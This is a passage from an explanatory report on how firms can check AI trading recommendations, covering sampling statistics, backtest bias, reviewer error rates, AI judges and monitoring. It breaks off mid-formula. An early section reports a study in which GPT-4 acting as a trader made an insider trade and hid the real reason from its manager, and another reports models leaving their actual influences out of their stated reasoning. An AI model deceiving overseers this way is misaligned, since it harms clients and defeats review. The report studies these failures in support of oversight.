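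Some faults arise across firms, and a firm cannot find them by checking more of its own recommendations. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that a firm can validate its own strategy correctly and still not know how many competitors are trading on the same news. Finding out requires data from several firms, which a regulator or an exchange could collect.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

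Reviewers rely heavily on the reasons that come with a recommendation, but those reasons may not be what produced it. The best-known demonstration, now mainly of historical interest, is *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), in which GPT-4 acted as a trader at a simulated company. The model received an inside tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, despite knowing that management disapproved of insider trading. It consistently hid the real reason in its reports to its manager, so a reviewer who saw only those reports would have had no cause to object.

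The stated reasons can be wrong without any such concealment. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites 2025 work showing that the concepts a model names in an explanation can differ from those that affect its answer. Kohli cites a similar finding for trading agents.

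Reading an explanation more carefully will not show whether the model relied on the evidence cited in it. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026), which evaluates models that imitate investors, has people judge whether an explanation is specific, plausible and grounded in the evidence. It tests reliance separately, by removing the cited evidence and checking whether the predicted trade changes.

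The firm could apply the same test to the three reasons for selling the chip maker's shares. If it deletes the client's need for cash and the system still recommends the sale, that need may still have been a real reason, because the breach of the 10% limit might have been enough by itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes the same difficulty with refused applications, where correcting one cited problem changes nothing if another is enough for refusal. To find out which reasons matter, the firm would have to try all eight combinations of the three, several times each.

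Deleting the stated reasons cannot reveal an influence that the explanation omits, so the firm also has to add suspected influences to its test prompts. It could tell the system in a random half of the prompts that the firm earns more from one bond fund, then compare how often the system recommends that fund in each half. If the share rises from 30% to 40%, about 360 prompts in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Reviewers could then read the recommendations of that fund from the half with the added information to see whether any mention the firm's earnings.

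### Why profit is a weak check

It is tempting to skip all this and see whether the recommendations make money. But profits vary so much by chance that even a useful system takes a long time to prove itself. Suppose a system picks the right direction in 52% of trades, and the firm wants to tell this from the 50% that a coin would achieve. It accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a coin for a skilled system and wants an 80% chance of recognising real skill. The number of independent trades it needs is

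*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 3,860

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. The 0.02 is the gap between the two hit rates. The formula squares this gap, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of trades needed. A system with a 55% hit rate needs about 620. The Spanish stock ratings that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk studied cover 350 combinations of share and month, too few to show whether correcting the models' mistakes changed the hit rate.

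A week of data is not enough even for a firm with 20,000 recommendations a month, because its trades are not independent. Most share prices rise and fall together, and crowding puts many clients into the same position. If the outcomes of a day's 1,000 recommendations have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so they provide as much information as about 20 independent trades. Collecting the equivalent of 3,860 independent trades would then take almost ten months, or longer if clients hold positions for weeks and the results overlap. Measuring each trade against the market index would remove some of the shared movement.

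Errors in the recommendations are even harder to detect from profit. Suppose sound recommendations are right 55% of the time, but 5% of the firm's recommendations contain an error that makes them no better than a coin toss. The overall hit rate falls only to 54.75%. Even if the firm knew that sound recommendations were right exactly 55% of the time, it would need about 245,000 independent trades to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A random sample of 300 recommendations would contain about 15 faulty ones, which reviewers could find by checking the sources.

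### When the model already knows the prices

To avoid waiting for live results, firms run backtests, in which the system makes recommendations for past dates and software calculates how they would have performed. A backtest works only if the system has no information from after each date. A language model's training data may cover later events, which gives the model an unfair advantage known as look-ahead bias.

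A model can appear skilled in a backtest by remembering the outcomes of a small share of the trades. If it remembers 4% of them and guesses the rest, its hit rate is 4% + 96% × 0.5, or 52%. If it remembers 10%, the hit rate is 55%. A larger backtest only makes the firm more certain of a hit rate that will not hold in live trading.

Choosing dates after the model's stated training cutoff reduces look-ahead bias but may not remove it. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, cite cases where models gave specific information about events after their stated cutoff. A system that searches the web has another source of hindsight, because publishers often edit a page but leave its original date, and search engines rank old documents partly by how important they later turned out to be. Of the 164 papers on language models in finance that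 Kong and colleagues reviewed, only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

Even fewer papers, 1.2%, mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a backtest leaves out companies that failed or left the stock market. If the system would have recommended buying one of them, the backtest does not count the loss.

To guard against both problems, Kong and colleagues recommend using documents archived as they stood on each date and a list of all companies that existed then. A firm can also test the model with and without the company's name and the dates. If the hit rate falls sharply when these are hidden, the model was probably relying on memory, although hiding them may also have kept it from using relevant knowledge about the company. Recommendations issued in live use avoid hindsight altogether, but the firm then needs those ten months of results and has to start again whenever it replaces the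 model.

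## How often human reviewers miss errors

Profits and backtests reveal little about individual faults, so a firm depends on its reviewers to recognise them. The earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of faulty items. No published experiment seems to have measured this share for trading recommendations. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who search images for rare objects, experts who check AI judgements in medicine and teaching, and accountants who use AI software.

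### When errors are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a bit like X-rays of suitcases. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images contained one, they missed 30% and decided much faster that an image was empty. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

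Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare, even in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers.

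People can miss a far larger share of targets when the targets are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a luggage-screening game. The players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A fault that affects one trading recommendation in 1,000 (0.1%) would be as rare as the items in the 27% group.

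In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from other items, but they demanded stronger evidence before reporting one. Professionals did this about as much as novices. The average size of the shift is less certain, because effects were larger in small studies, which may indicate publication bias.

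It is unclear how much of this applies to reading documents. The nearest comparison is probably *You shall not pass*, in which people checked whether pairs of identity photos matched. They made more errors on matching pairs when only 20% of pairs matched, and more on mismatching pairs when only 20% were mismatched. In a trading recommendation, the rarity of errors should matter little for fixed checks, since 160 shares at $125 come to $20,000 however seldom the system gets it wrong. It could matter a lot when the reviewer must decide how long to search a filing for a figure described as undisclosed, or whether a doubtful fit is bad enough to report.

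Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward overlooking rare items when they learned after every item whether they had been right, because most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the effect disappeared in some tasks and reversed in others, where people began to count borderline items as examples of the rare category. Trading reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so as serious errors become rarer, they may start reporting trivial ones instead.

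### When the text comes from an AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing problems that the software did not flag. A trading reviewer can make the first kind by accepting a misread revenue figure and the second by overlooking a conflict of interest that the recommendation does not mention.

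*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment fairly close to the trading reviewer's task. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and whether the pace suited a particular student. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The participants caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound scores.

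The conditions favoured the experts. They had already formed their own opinions, the instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong, and the researchers counted only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. Errors were also common, because the researchers had altered over a quarter of the scores. But teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and trading reviewers may find a wrong revenue figure easier to spot.

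Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

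Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Cadets differ from the public in more than their training, so this is only weak evidence that training helps. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing their own kind of work, while five of the other nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. A firm's reviewers are closer to the experts if they have enough time and a reason to care about the result.

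In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of the 560 assessments with advice, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, the AI helped them correct a mistake. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not change how often the experts were misled, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

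The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Skipping a check can be a sensible use of time. In a test of an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assumes that checking a whole financial draft takes 27 minutes and that a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every draft in full then saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The test did not measure human reviewers, but the same arithmetic would apply to an analyst checking a draft for her own use. It does not apply to someone reading a random sample of 1.5%, because each faulty recommendation in the sample represents about 67 in the month's output.

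### What accountants do with AI suggestions

Luo and colleagues write that professionals concentrate their review of AI output on the parts where the AI signals low confidence. They cite a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The software in the study sorted transactions into accounting categories and gave each suggestion a confidence score.

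Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its suggestions even if the software had flagged them as uncertain. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants tended to follow the AI even when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. However, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) describes a pilot experiment in which participants with AI assistance categorised accounts faster and more accurately.

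These results cover who intervenes and when, so they don't provide a sensitivity that a trading firm could use. Luo and colleagues also point out that an investment memo has no confidence signal, so the reader has to check everything.

Some professionals make the opposite mistake and discount good AI-supported advice. Gies Business (2026) describes research on auditors who did this defensively when they felt that AI threatened the adequacy of their skills. A trading reviewer with the same attitude might mark sound recommendations as faulty, which would inflate the firm's estimated error rate.

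### When reviewers disagree about fit

Reviewers can check a revenue figure against a filing, but two qualified people can read the same client file and honestly disagree about whether the advice suits the client. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens in reviews of financial advice. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the median expert's scores before seeing the AI were on average 0.87 points, on a 1-to-5 scale, from the group's consensus. Three of the ten qualities scored concerned fit with a described student, which resembles fit with a client, but the 0.87 figure covers all ten.

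A firm that has two people read the same recommendations should not rely on the percentage on which they agree. Suppose each marks six of 300 recommendations as unsuitable, and three of these are the same. They agree on 294 of the 300, or 98%, but almost all of that is agreement that nothing is wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>observed</sub> − *P*<sub>chance</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>chance</sub>)

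Two people who each mark 2% of items at random agree 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08% of the time. With observed agreement of 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The firm also has to decide what to do with the six recommendations that only one person marked. Counting all nine marked recommendations as errors gives an error rate of 3%, and counting only the three that both people marked gives 1%.

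A written error definition should reduce such disputes, although there is little direct evidence of how much. When people audited the refuted labels in the memo study, most of their disagreements with the software involved the reporting period, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was relevant but too weak to prove a contradiction. A firm can write rules for all of these. Questions of fit are harder to settle with rules, and the experts who scored the teaching videos disagreed even though they had a detailed rubric.

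### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

A firm can plant known faults to estimate how many its reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method as a routine quality check. For example, someone outside the review team could copy a sound recommendation, change a 4% rise in revenue to a 4% fall, and add the copy to the reviewers' queue. The firm has to keep the copy away from clients and leave it out of the error rate.

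If the reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. Planting six errors a month would take just over eight months to reach 50 and would raise the share of faulty items in the queue from 1.45% to about 3.4%. Planting all 50 in one month would raise that share to nearly 18%. The radiologists caught 70% of cancers when cancers were rare and 88% when they were common, so a test with a high share of errors could overstate the reviewers' usual sensitivity.

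The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions of information. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but omissions matter in investment texts. Of the 402 refuted claims in Codex's memos, 132 wrongly stated that a company had not disclosed a figure.

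Planting errors may be more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people slow down. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also produced more false alarms. A trading firm could try starting the day with a few practice items, many of them faulty, and telling reviewers how they did. It would also have to include items it knows to be sound, so that it could measure the false-alarm rate.

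### Reading the same recommendation twice

In a blind second reading, another person reviews the same recommendation without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. If each reviewer catches 70% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. In practice the combined rate is usually lower, because subtle faults are hard for both reviewers to see and they miss some of the same ones.

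Readers who miss different errors can catch many more together than alone. In Litvak's test, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. For human screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. The second reader probably needs to work alone, since having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in the visual-search experiments.

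Reading each recommendation twice halves the number the firm can review, from 300 to 150 if it has time for 300 readings a month. If reviewers find no faults, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4% for single reading at 70% sensitivity and 2.2% for double reading at 91%. At an error rate of 1%, single reading also finds more faulty recommendations on average, 2.1 a month compared with 1.4. Double reading makes more sense before release, when any fault the reviewers miss would reach a client.

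Having a second person read a small number of the same recommendations can also help the firm estimate sensitivity without planting faults. Suppose the second reader finds 40 confirmed faults over a year, and the first reader had caught 24 of them. The first reader's estimated sensitivity is 24/40, or 60%. This is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out faults that neither reader can see.

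### What reviewers should see

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation may itself contain unsupported claims, so reviewers need the source documents. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact table in a filing should therefore help reviewers more than another paragraph of reasons. No experiment seems to have tested this on trading recommendations.

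Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. A trading reviewer could read the client's file and write down what advice would be reasonable before opening the recommendation. This takes longer, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that mandatory checks can become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first view. It is also only a partial remedy, since the experts who estimated tumour cells made their own judgements first and still sometimes gave up a correct one.

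The evidence on hiding the model's confidence is mixed. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer reported searching the internet for 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Checking did not differ significantly between wrong and right answers when people saw no score or saw scores for individual word fragments. A useful score can therefore direct attention to errors, but it may also encourage reviewers to skim items where the model is confident but wrong. For a random sample, the firm could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, then show it and record any change separately.

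## Manual samples compared with automated monitoring

A firm whose reviewers read 300 of its 20,000 recommendations a month leaves 98.5% of them unread. Software can check all 20,000 much sooner, using fixed rules, statistical alarms or AI judges. But each of these methods finds only certain faults, and checking the false alarms can take more time than the reviewers have.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks a recommendation against a value the firm has on record. To apply the 10% limit on any single share, software divides the value of the client's holding after the recommended trade by the value of the account. The client with $60,000 of the chip maker's shares in a $400,000 account would be at exactly 10% after selling 160 of them, so that recommendation passes. Selling only 100 would leave her at 11.9%, and the software would send the recommendation back.

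A restricted list is simpler. It names securities the firm may not recommend, for example because the firm is advising the company that issued them on a takeover. Software blocks any recommendation that mentions a security on the list.

Matching figures to filings takes more steps. To check the claim that revenue fell 4%, software has to identify the measure and the period, find both years' revenue in the filing, recalculate the change and compare it with the claim. US companies tag the main figures in their financial statements in a machine-readable format, which makes revenue easy to look up. A figure that appears only in the text of an earnings release is harder to find. The software can also pick the wrong period. In the memo study, it approved a cash flow figure as quarterly when the figure was almost certainly annual.

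Rules are fast, cheap to run and consistent, but they find only faults that somebody defined beforehand. They can also rely on the same bad data as the system they check. Suppose a price feed shows the chip maker at $62.50 instead of $125. The client's holding then appears to be $30,000 in an account of $370,000, or 8.1%, so neither the model nor the rule detects that she is over the limit. The rule is an independent check only if it gets its prices from a different source.

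### Alarms for unusual patterns

A statistical alarm tracks a number that describes each day's output, such as the share of recommendations to sell. The firm sets limits around the usual value, often three standard deviations either way, and investigates any day when the number falls outside them.

Suppose 30% of recommendations are usually to sell, and an automated monitor raises an alarm when the daily share is more than three standard deviations from that figure. If the day's 1,000 recommendations were independent, the limits would be about 26% and 34%. But the same news affects many recommendations at once. With a correlation of 0.05 between them, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to about 10 percentage points, and the limits widen so much that the share could double to 60% without raising an alarm. A firm should therefore base its limits on how much the share has varied from day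 to day.

*Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, gives the example of an investment firm that sees trading in small technology shares rise across many client accounts. The investment firm might then investigate whether an AI tool is driving the trades and whether the shares suit all those clients.

Whether an alarm detects a fault depends on which number it tracks. If a broken data feed turns 20 of the day's recommendations into advice to sell, the share of sell recommendations rises from 30% to 32% at most, too little to notice. If the same fault also makes those 20 recommendations describe revenue as "not disclosed", a phrase that normally appears about five times a day, the count rises to about 25, and an alarm set at 12 goes off on the first day. A random sample of 15 recommendations a day takes almost four days on average to include one of the faulty ones.

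However, the firm would have to think of counting that phrase, and every extra number it tracks adds false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations and normally distributed data, tracking 50 numbers over 20 trading days produces about 2.7 false alarms a month. Alarms also respond only to change, so they would miss a system that has given too much weight to clients' risk tolerance since its first day, because its output would look stable.

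### AI judges

An AI judge can attempt checks that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the advice fits the client. The firm gives the judge a rubric (a list of criteria), the recommendation, the client's profile and the source documents. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, usually with a reason, and other software then releases the recommendation or holds it for a person to review.

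He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested how well models find errors in financial documents. They planted 4,123 errors in 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, including research reports, contracts and prospectuses. The table compares people with GPT-4o, the best model tested. An answer counted as correct only if it identified both the sentence containing the error and the type of error.

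| Kind of error | Errors people found | Errors GPT-4o found | People's reports that were right | GPT-4o's reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as an impossible date | 61% | 79% | 83% | 39% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 45% | 52% | 85% | 43% |
| Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 44% | 57% | 85% | 28% |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but most of the errors it flagged were false alarms. In one case, it marked "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report. The comparison may also overstate GPT-4o's ability, because He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the errors. But they ran the tests in May 2025, and newer models probably do better.

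Models did much worse on long documents. The best score for any model fell from about 60% on industry research reports to 10% on bond prospectuses. The score combines the share of errors a model found with the share of its flagged errors that were real. A trading recommendation is short, but the filing a judge has to check it against may be very long.

A judge can also detect a fault without the firm learning of it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent built by their own company. In one batch of test conversations, people found nine recurring faults and the automated check caught two of them. In another, people confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none.

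The judge had recorded many of the problems, noting a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. But its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or basket contents under tone of voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule.

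The check was worst at detecting faults that involved several turns of a conversation. For example, a customer with dairy products in the basket mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order. A similar fault could occur in trading if the woman with the chip maker's shares says in a chat that she no longer wants to buy a house, and the system still recommends selling to pay for it. A judge given only the final recommendation and last year's profile cannot detect this.

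The exact rates in the study have little bearing on trading, since the test conversations were deliberately difficult and a single analyst identified the 23 defects. But a trading firm could easily make the same mistakes with its rubric and its software. It can test for them by planting a faulty recommendation and checking that the system stops it.

There is less evidence on AI judges of financial advice. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), AI judges chose the same answer as people in 78.7% of paired comparisons of personalised advice, where guessing would give 50%. The pilot had 15 participants and measured which answer they preferred, not whether either answer contained an error.

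A judge may also share the blind spots of the model it checks. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) cites research showing that AI judges favour their own output, longer answers and answers in certain positions. Using several judges does not reliably correct such errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three other language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases. The median also never beat the most accurate single judge, and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points.

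### Why most flagged items are sound

Suppose 1% of the month's 20,000 recommendations are faulty, and an AI judge flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 180 of the 200 faulty recommendations and 990 of the 19,800 sound ones, so only about 15% of the 1,170 flagged recommendations are faulty. The table shows how this percentage depends on the error rate of the recommendations.

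| Error rate | Flagged | Faulty among the flagged | Faulty but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,700 | 1,800 (67%) | 200 |
| 5% | 1,850 | 900 (49%) | 100 |
| 1% | 1,170 | 180 (15%) | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,017 | 18 (2%) | 2 |

If the firm fixes most of its faults and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the judge will still flag more than 1,000 recommendations a month. Reviewers would then find one real fault in about every 56 flagged items, and people tend to miss faults this rare.

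At 300 reviews a month, the firm would need nearly four months to read the 1,170 flagged recommendations. The judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.6% to reduce the number flagged to 300 without losing sensitivity.

Even so, the judge is very useful for finding faults. A random 300 of the flagged recommendations contain about 46 faulty ones, compared with three in a random 300 from the whole month. If each review costs $20 and each AI verdict costs five cents, random sampling costs $2,000 per faulty recommendation found. Using the judge reduces that to about $150, including its verdicts on all 20,000 recommendations. Most of the remaining cost comes from reviewing false alarms, and reviewing all 990 of them would cost nearly $20,000.

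### Recommendations that cannot wait

Debevoise argues that AI tools will produce time-sensitive recommendations so quickly that people will struggle to approve them before the trade loses its value. This is convincing for a trade on breaking news, where a delay of minutes can matter, but much less so for moving a client near retirement into a bond fund, which can usually wait a day. Debevoise still advises firms to have a qualified professional evaluate AI-generated advice before anyone acts on it.

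A firm could hold only the flagged recommendations for approval. The judge in the example flags about 59 a day, nine of them faulty. If reviewers read a total of 15 a day, the backlog would grow by about 44 a day, and most of the clients kept waiting would be waiting for sound advice. Automatic blocking therefore works best for rules with very few false alarms, such as a restricted list. The firm can release recommendations that only the judge has flagged and review some of them afterwards, but some clients will then trade on faulty advice.

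The argument about speed does not apply to random samples drawn after release, because reviewing them does not delay any trade. The table compares such a sample with the automated checks.

| | Fixed rules | Statistical alarms | AI judge | Random manual sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every recommendation | The day's output as a whole | Every recommendation | 1.5% of recommendations |
| Speed | Under a second | About a day | Usually seconds | About four days to reach a new 2% fault |
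| Main cost | Writing and updating rules | Investigating false alarms | Reading flagged items | Reading sampled items |
| Faults it can find | Those defined in advance | Changes in a tracked number | Those covered by its rubric and documents | Any that a reviewer can recognise from the file |
| Independence from the system | High if the data come from elsewhere | Limited, because past output sets the norm | Low if the models are similar | High, unless reviewers defer to the AI |

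### Using a model to estimate the error rate

Finding faults and measuring how common they are require different things from a model. Choi and colleagues tested two ways a model might reduce the number of human checks needed for an estimate.

One sampling method is to group a model's answers by stated confidence, then check a random sample from each group. In the experiment with GPT-5.5's exam answers, 200 checks divided in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points. Giving every group the same number of checks raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the checks went to groups with few answers. An equal split would need about 3.4 times as many checks to match the proportional sample. Even with perfect knowledge of each group's variability, Neyman allocation had an error of 2.41 points, only slightly lower than the proportional sample's.

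The models' stated confidence was often far too high. On questions with images, one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points. The estimates are still valid because confidence only determines the groups, and random checks within each group measure accuracy. A trading firm could group its recommendations in the same way.

The other approach uses an automated judge. People mark some answers to measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones. The judge then marks thousands more, and correcting its acceptance rate for these two measured rates gives an estimate of accuracy. Extra verdicts make the acceptance rate more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

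Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven, which gives 56 pairs on each of two tests. Using the judge's verdicts required fewer human marks than a plain random sample of equal precision for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, which consists of text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The largest saving was 31% of the human marks, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but an estimate based on its verdicts would have needed four times as many human marks as direct checking.

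The judge's running costs reduce the savings further. For the six successful pairs, the judge saved money only if a human mark cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from nine cents to $21.55. At $20 per human review, the judge would save money for five of the six pairs.

These results are probably optimistic for a trading firm. They come from multiple-choice questions with known answers, and they depend on the judge behaving the same way after calibration. They also leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate the judge. At an error rate of 1%, a firm would need about 5,000 random reviews to collect 50 faulty recommendations. It could plant faulty recommendations instead, but those might be easier or harder for the judge to catch than real ones.

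The formula from Choi and colleagues shows how badly this approach suits rare errors. For an error rate *p*, a judge with sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* multiplies the number of human reviews needed by

[(1 − *p*)√(*f*(1 − *f*)) + *p*√(*s*(1 − *s*))]² / [*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)²]

With *p* = 1%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, this comes to 6.7, so the firm would need almost seven times as many human reviews with the judge as without it. Suppose the firm estimates the false-alarm rate from 300 sound recommendations and gets 5%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. The judge flags 5.85% of the month's output, which is within that range, so the firm cannot rule out that every flag is a false alarm. With the same error rate and sensitivity, the judge would save human reviews only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.75%.

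### Evaluation without human marks

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that no method can reliably measure a model's calibration from the judge's verdicts alone, though skipping the human marks might seem cheaper. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%.

The proof uses two hypothetical worlds in which a model gives the same answers to the same questions with the same confidence. The model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly in one world, while the gap between them is as large as possible in the other. A judge that works only from the questions and answers has the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate of the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, that estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the worlds, no matter how capable the judge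 is or how many answers it reads.

This is a worst-case result about calibration, not about the share of faulty recommendations. It also assumes that the judge has no information about the right answers. A judge that compares a revenue figure with the company's filing has such information, so the theorem doesn't show that its verdicts are worthless.

Wang's experiments add little support. Wang found no significant relationship between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration gap in 80% of cases according to the abstract, or 89% according to a later section. Some of these tests used only a few data points and were unlikely to detect a relationship. The paper is also a preprint by a single independent author.

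An automated judge's verdicts alone cannot show how often it is wrong, which is why the correction used by Choi and colleagues needs human marks. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case of a check that never flags anything, which leaves nothing to correct whatever the true error rate. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends calibrating judges against human-rated examples and having experts check them periodically in high-risk financial uses.

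### Reading flagged items and sampling the rest

A firm can have the judge mark every recommendation, then have people review the flagged ones and a random sample of those the judge passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reviews of flagged items alone cannot put a useful upper limit on the number of missed faults, so the random sample is needed even though it rarely turns up a fault. Even if all 18,830 unflagged recommendations were faulty, the people reading the 1,170 flagged ones would find the same results.

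In the example, 20 of the unflagged recommendations are faulty, and a random sample of 300 has only about a 27% chance of including any of them. If the sample contains no faults, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the judge missed no more than 185. Suppose the firm has also read all the flagged recommendations and confirmed 180 faults. It can then conclude, with the same confidence, only that the judge caught at least 180 of 365 faults, or 49%, although the true figure is 90%. This lower bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every fault they read.

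This plan takes 1,470 reviews, nearly five times the 300 that reviewers can do in a month. The firm could instead review a random 150 flagged recommendations and a random 150 unflagged ones, then weight the results by the size of each group. Compared with a simple random sample of 300, this would reduce the standard error of the overall error rate from 0.57 to about 0.30 percentage points and increase the number of faulty recommendations found from about three to 23. A simple random sample would need around 1,070 reviews to be as precise.

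Here the judge only sorts the recommendations into groups, which makes the estimate more precise. People determine how many in each group are faulty, so the judge's false-alarm rate doesn't have to be known.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee about what the judge missed. Even if all 150 sampled recommendations from the unflagged group are sound, up to 370 faulty ones could remain in that group. If one of the 150 is faulty, it counts as about 126 and adds 0.63 percentage points to the estimated error rate. The firm should therefore report the upper bound for the unflagged group along with the estimate.

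### Prediction-powered inference

A firm that already has a simple random sample can still use the judge's verdicts to improve its estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's verdicts on everything and corrects them using the items that people have also marked. If *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when the judge flags item *i*, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when a person finds it faulty, the estimated error rate is

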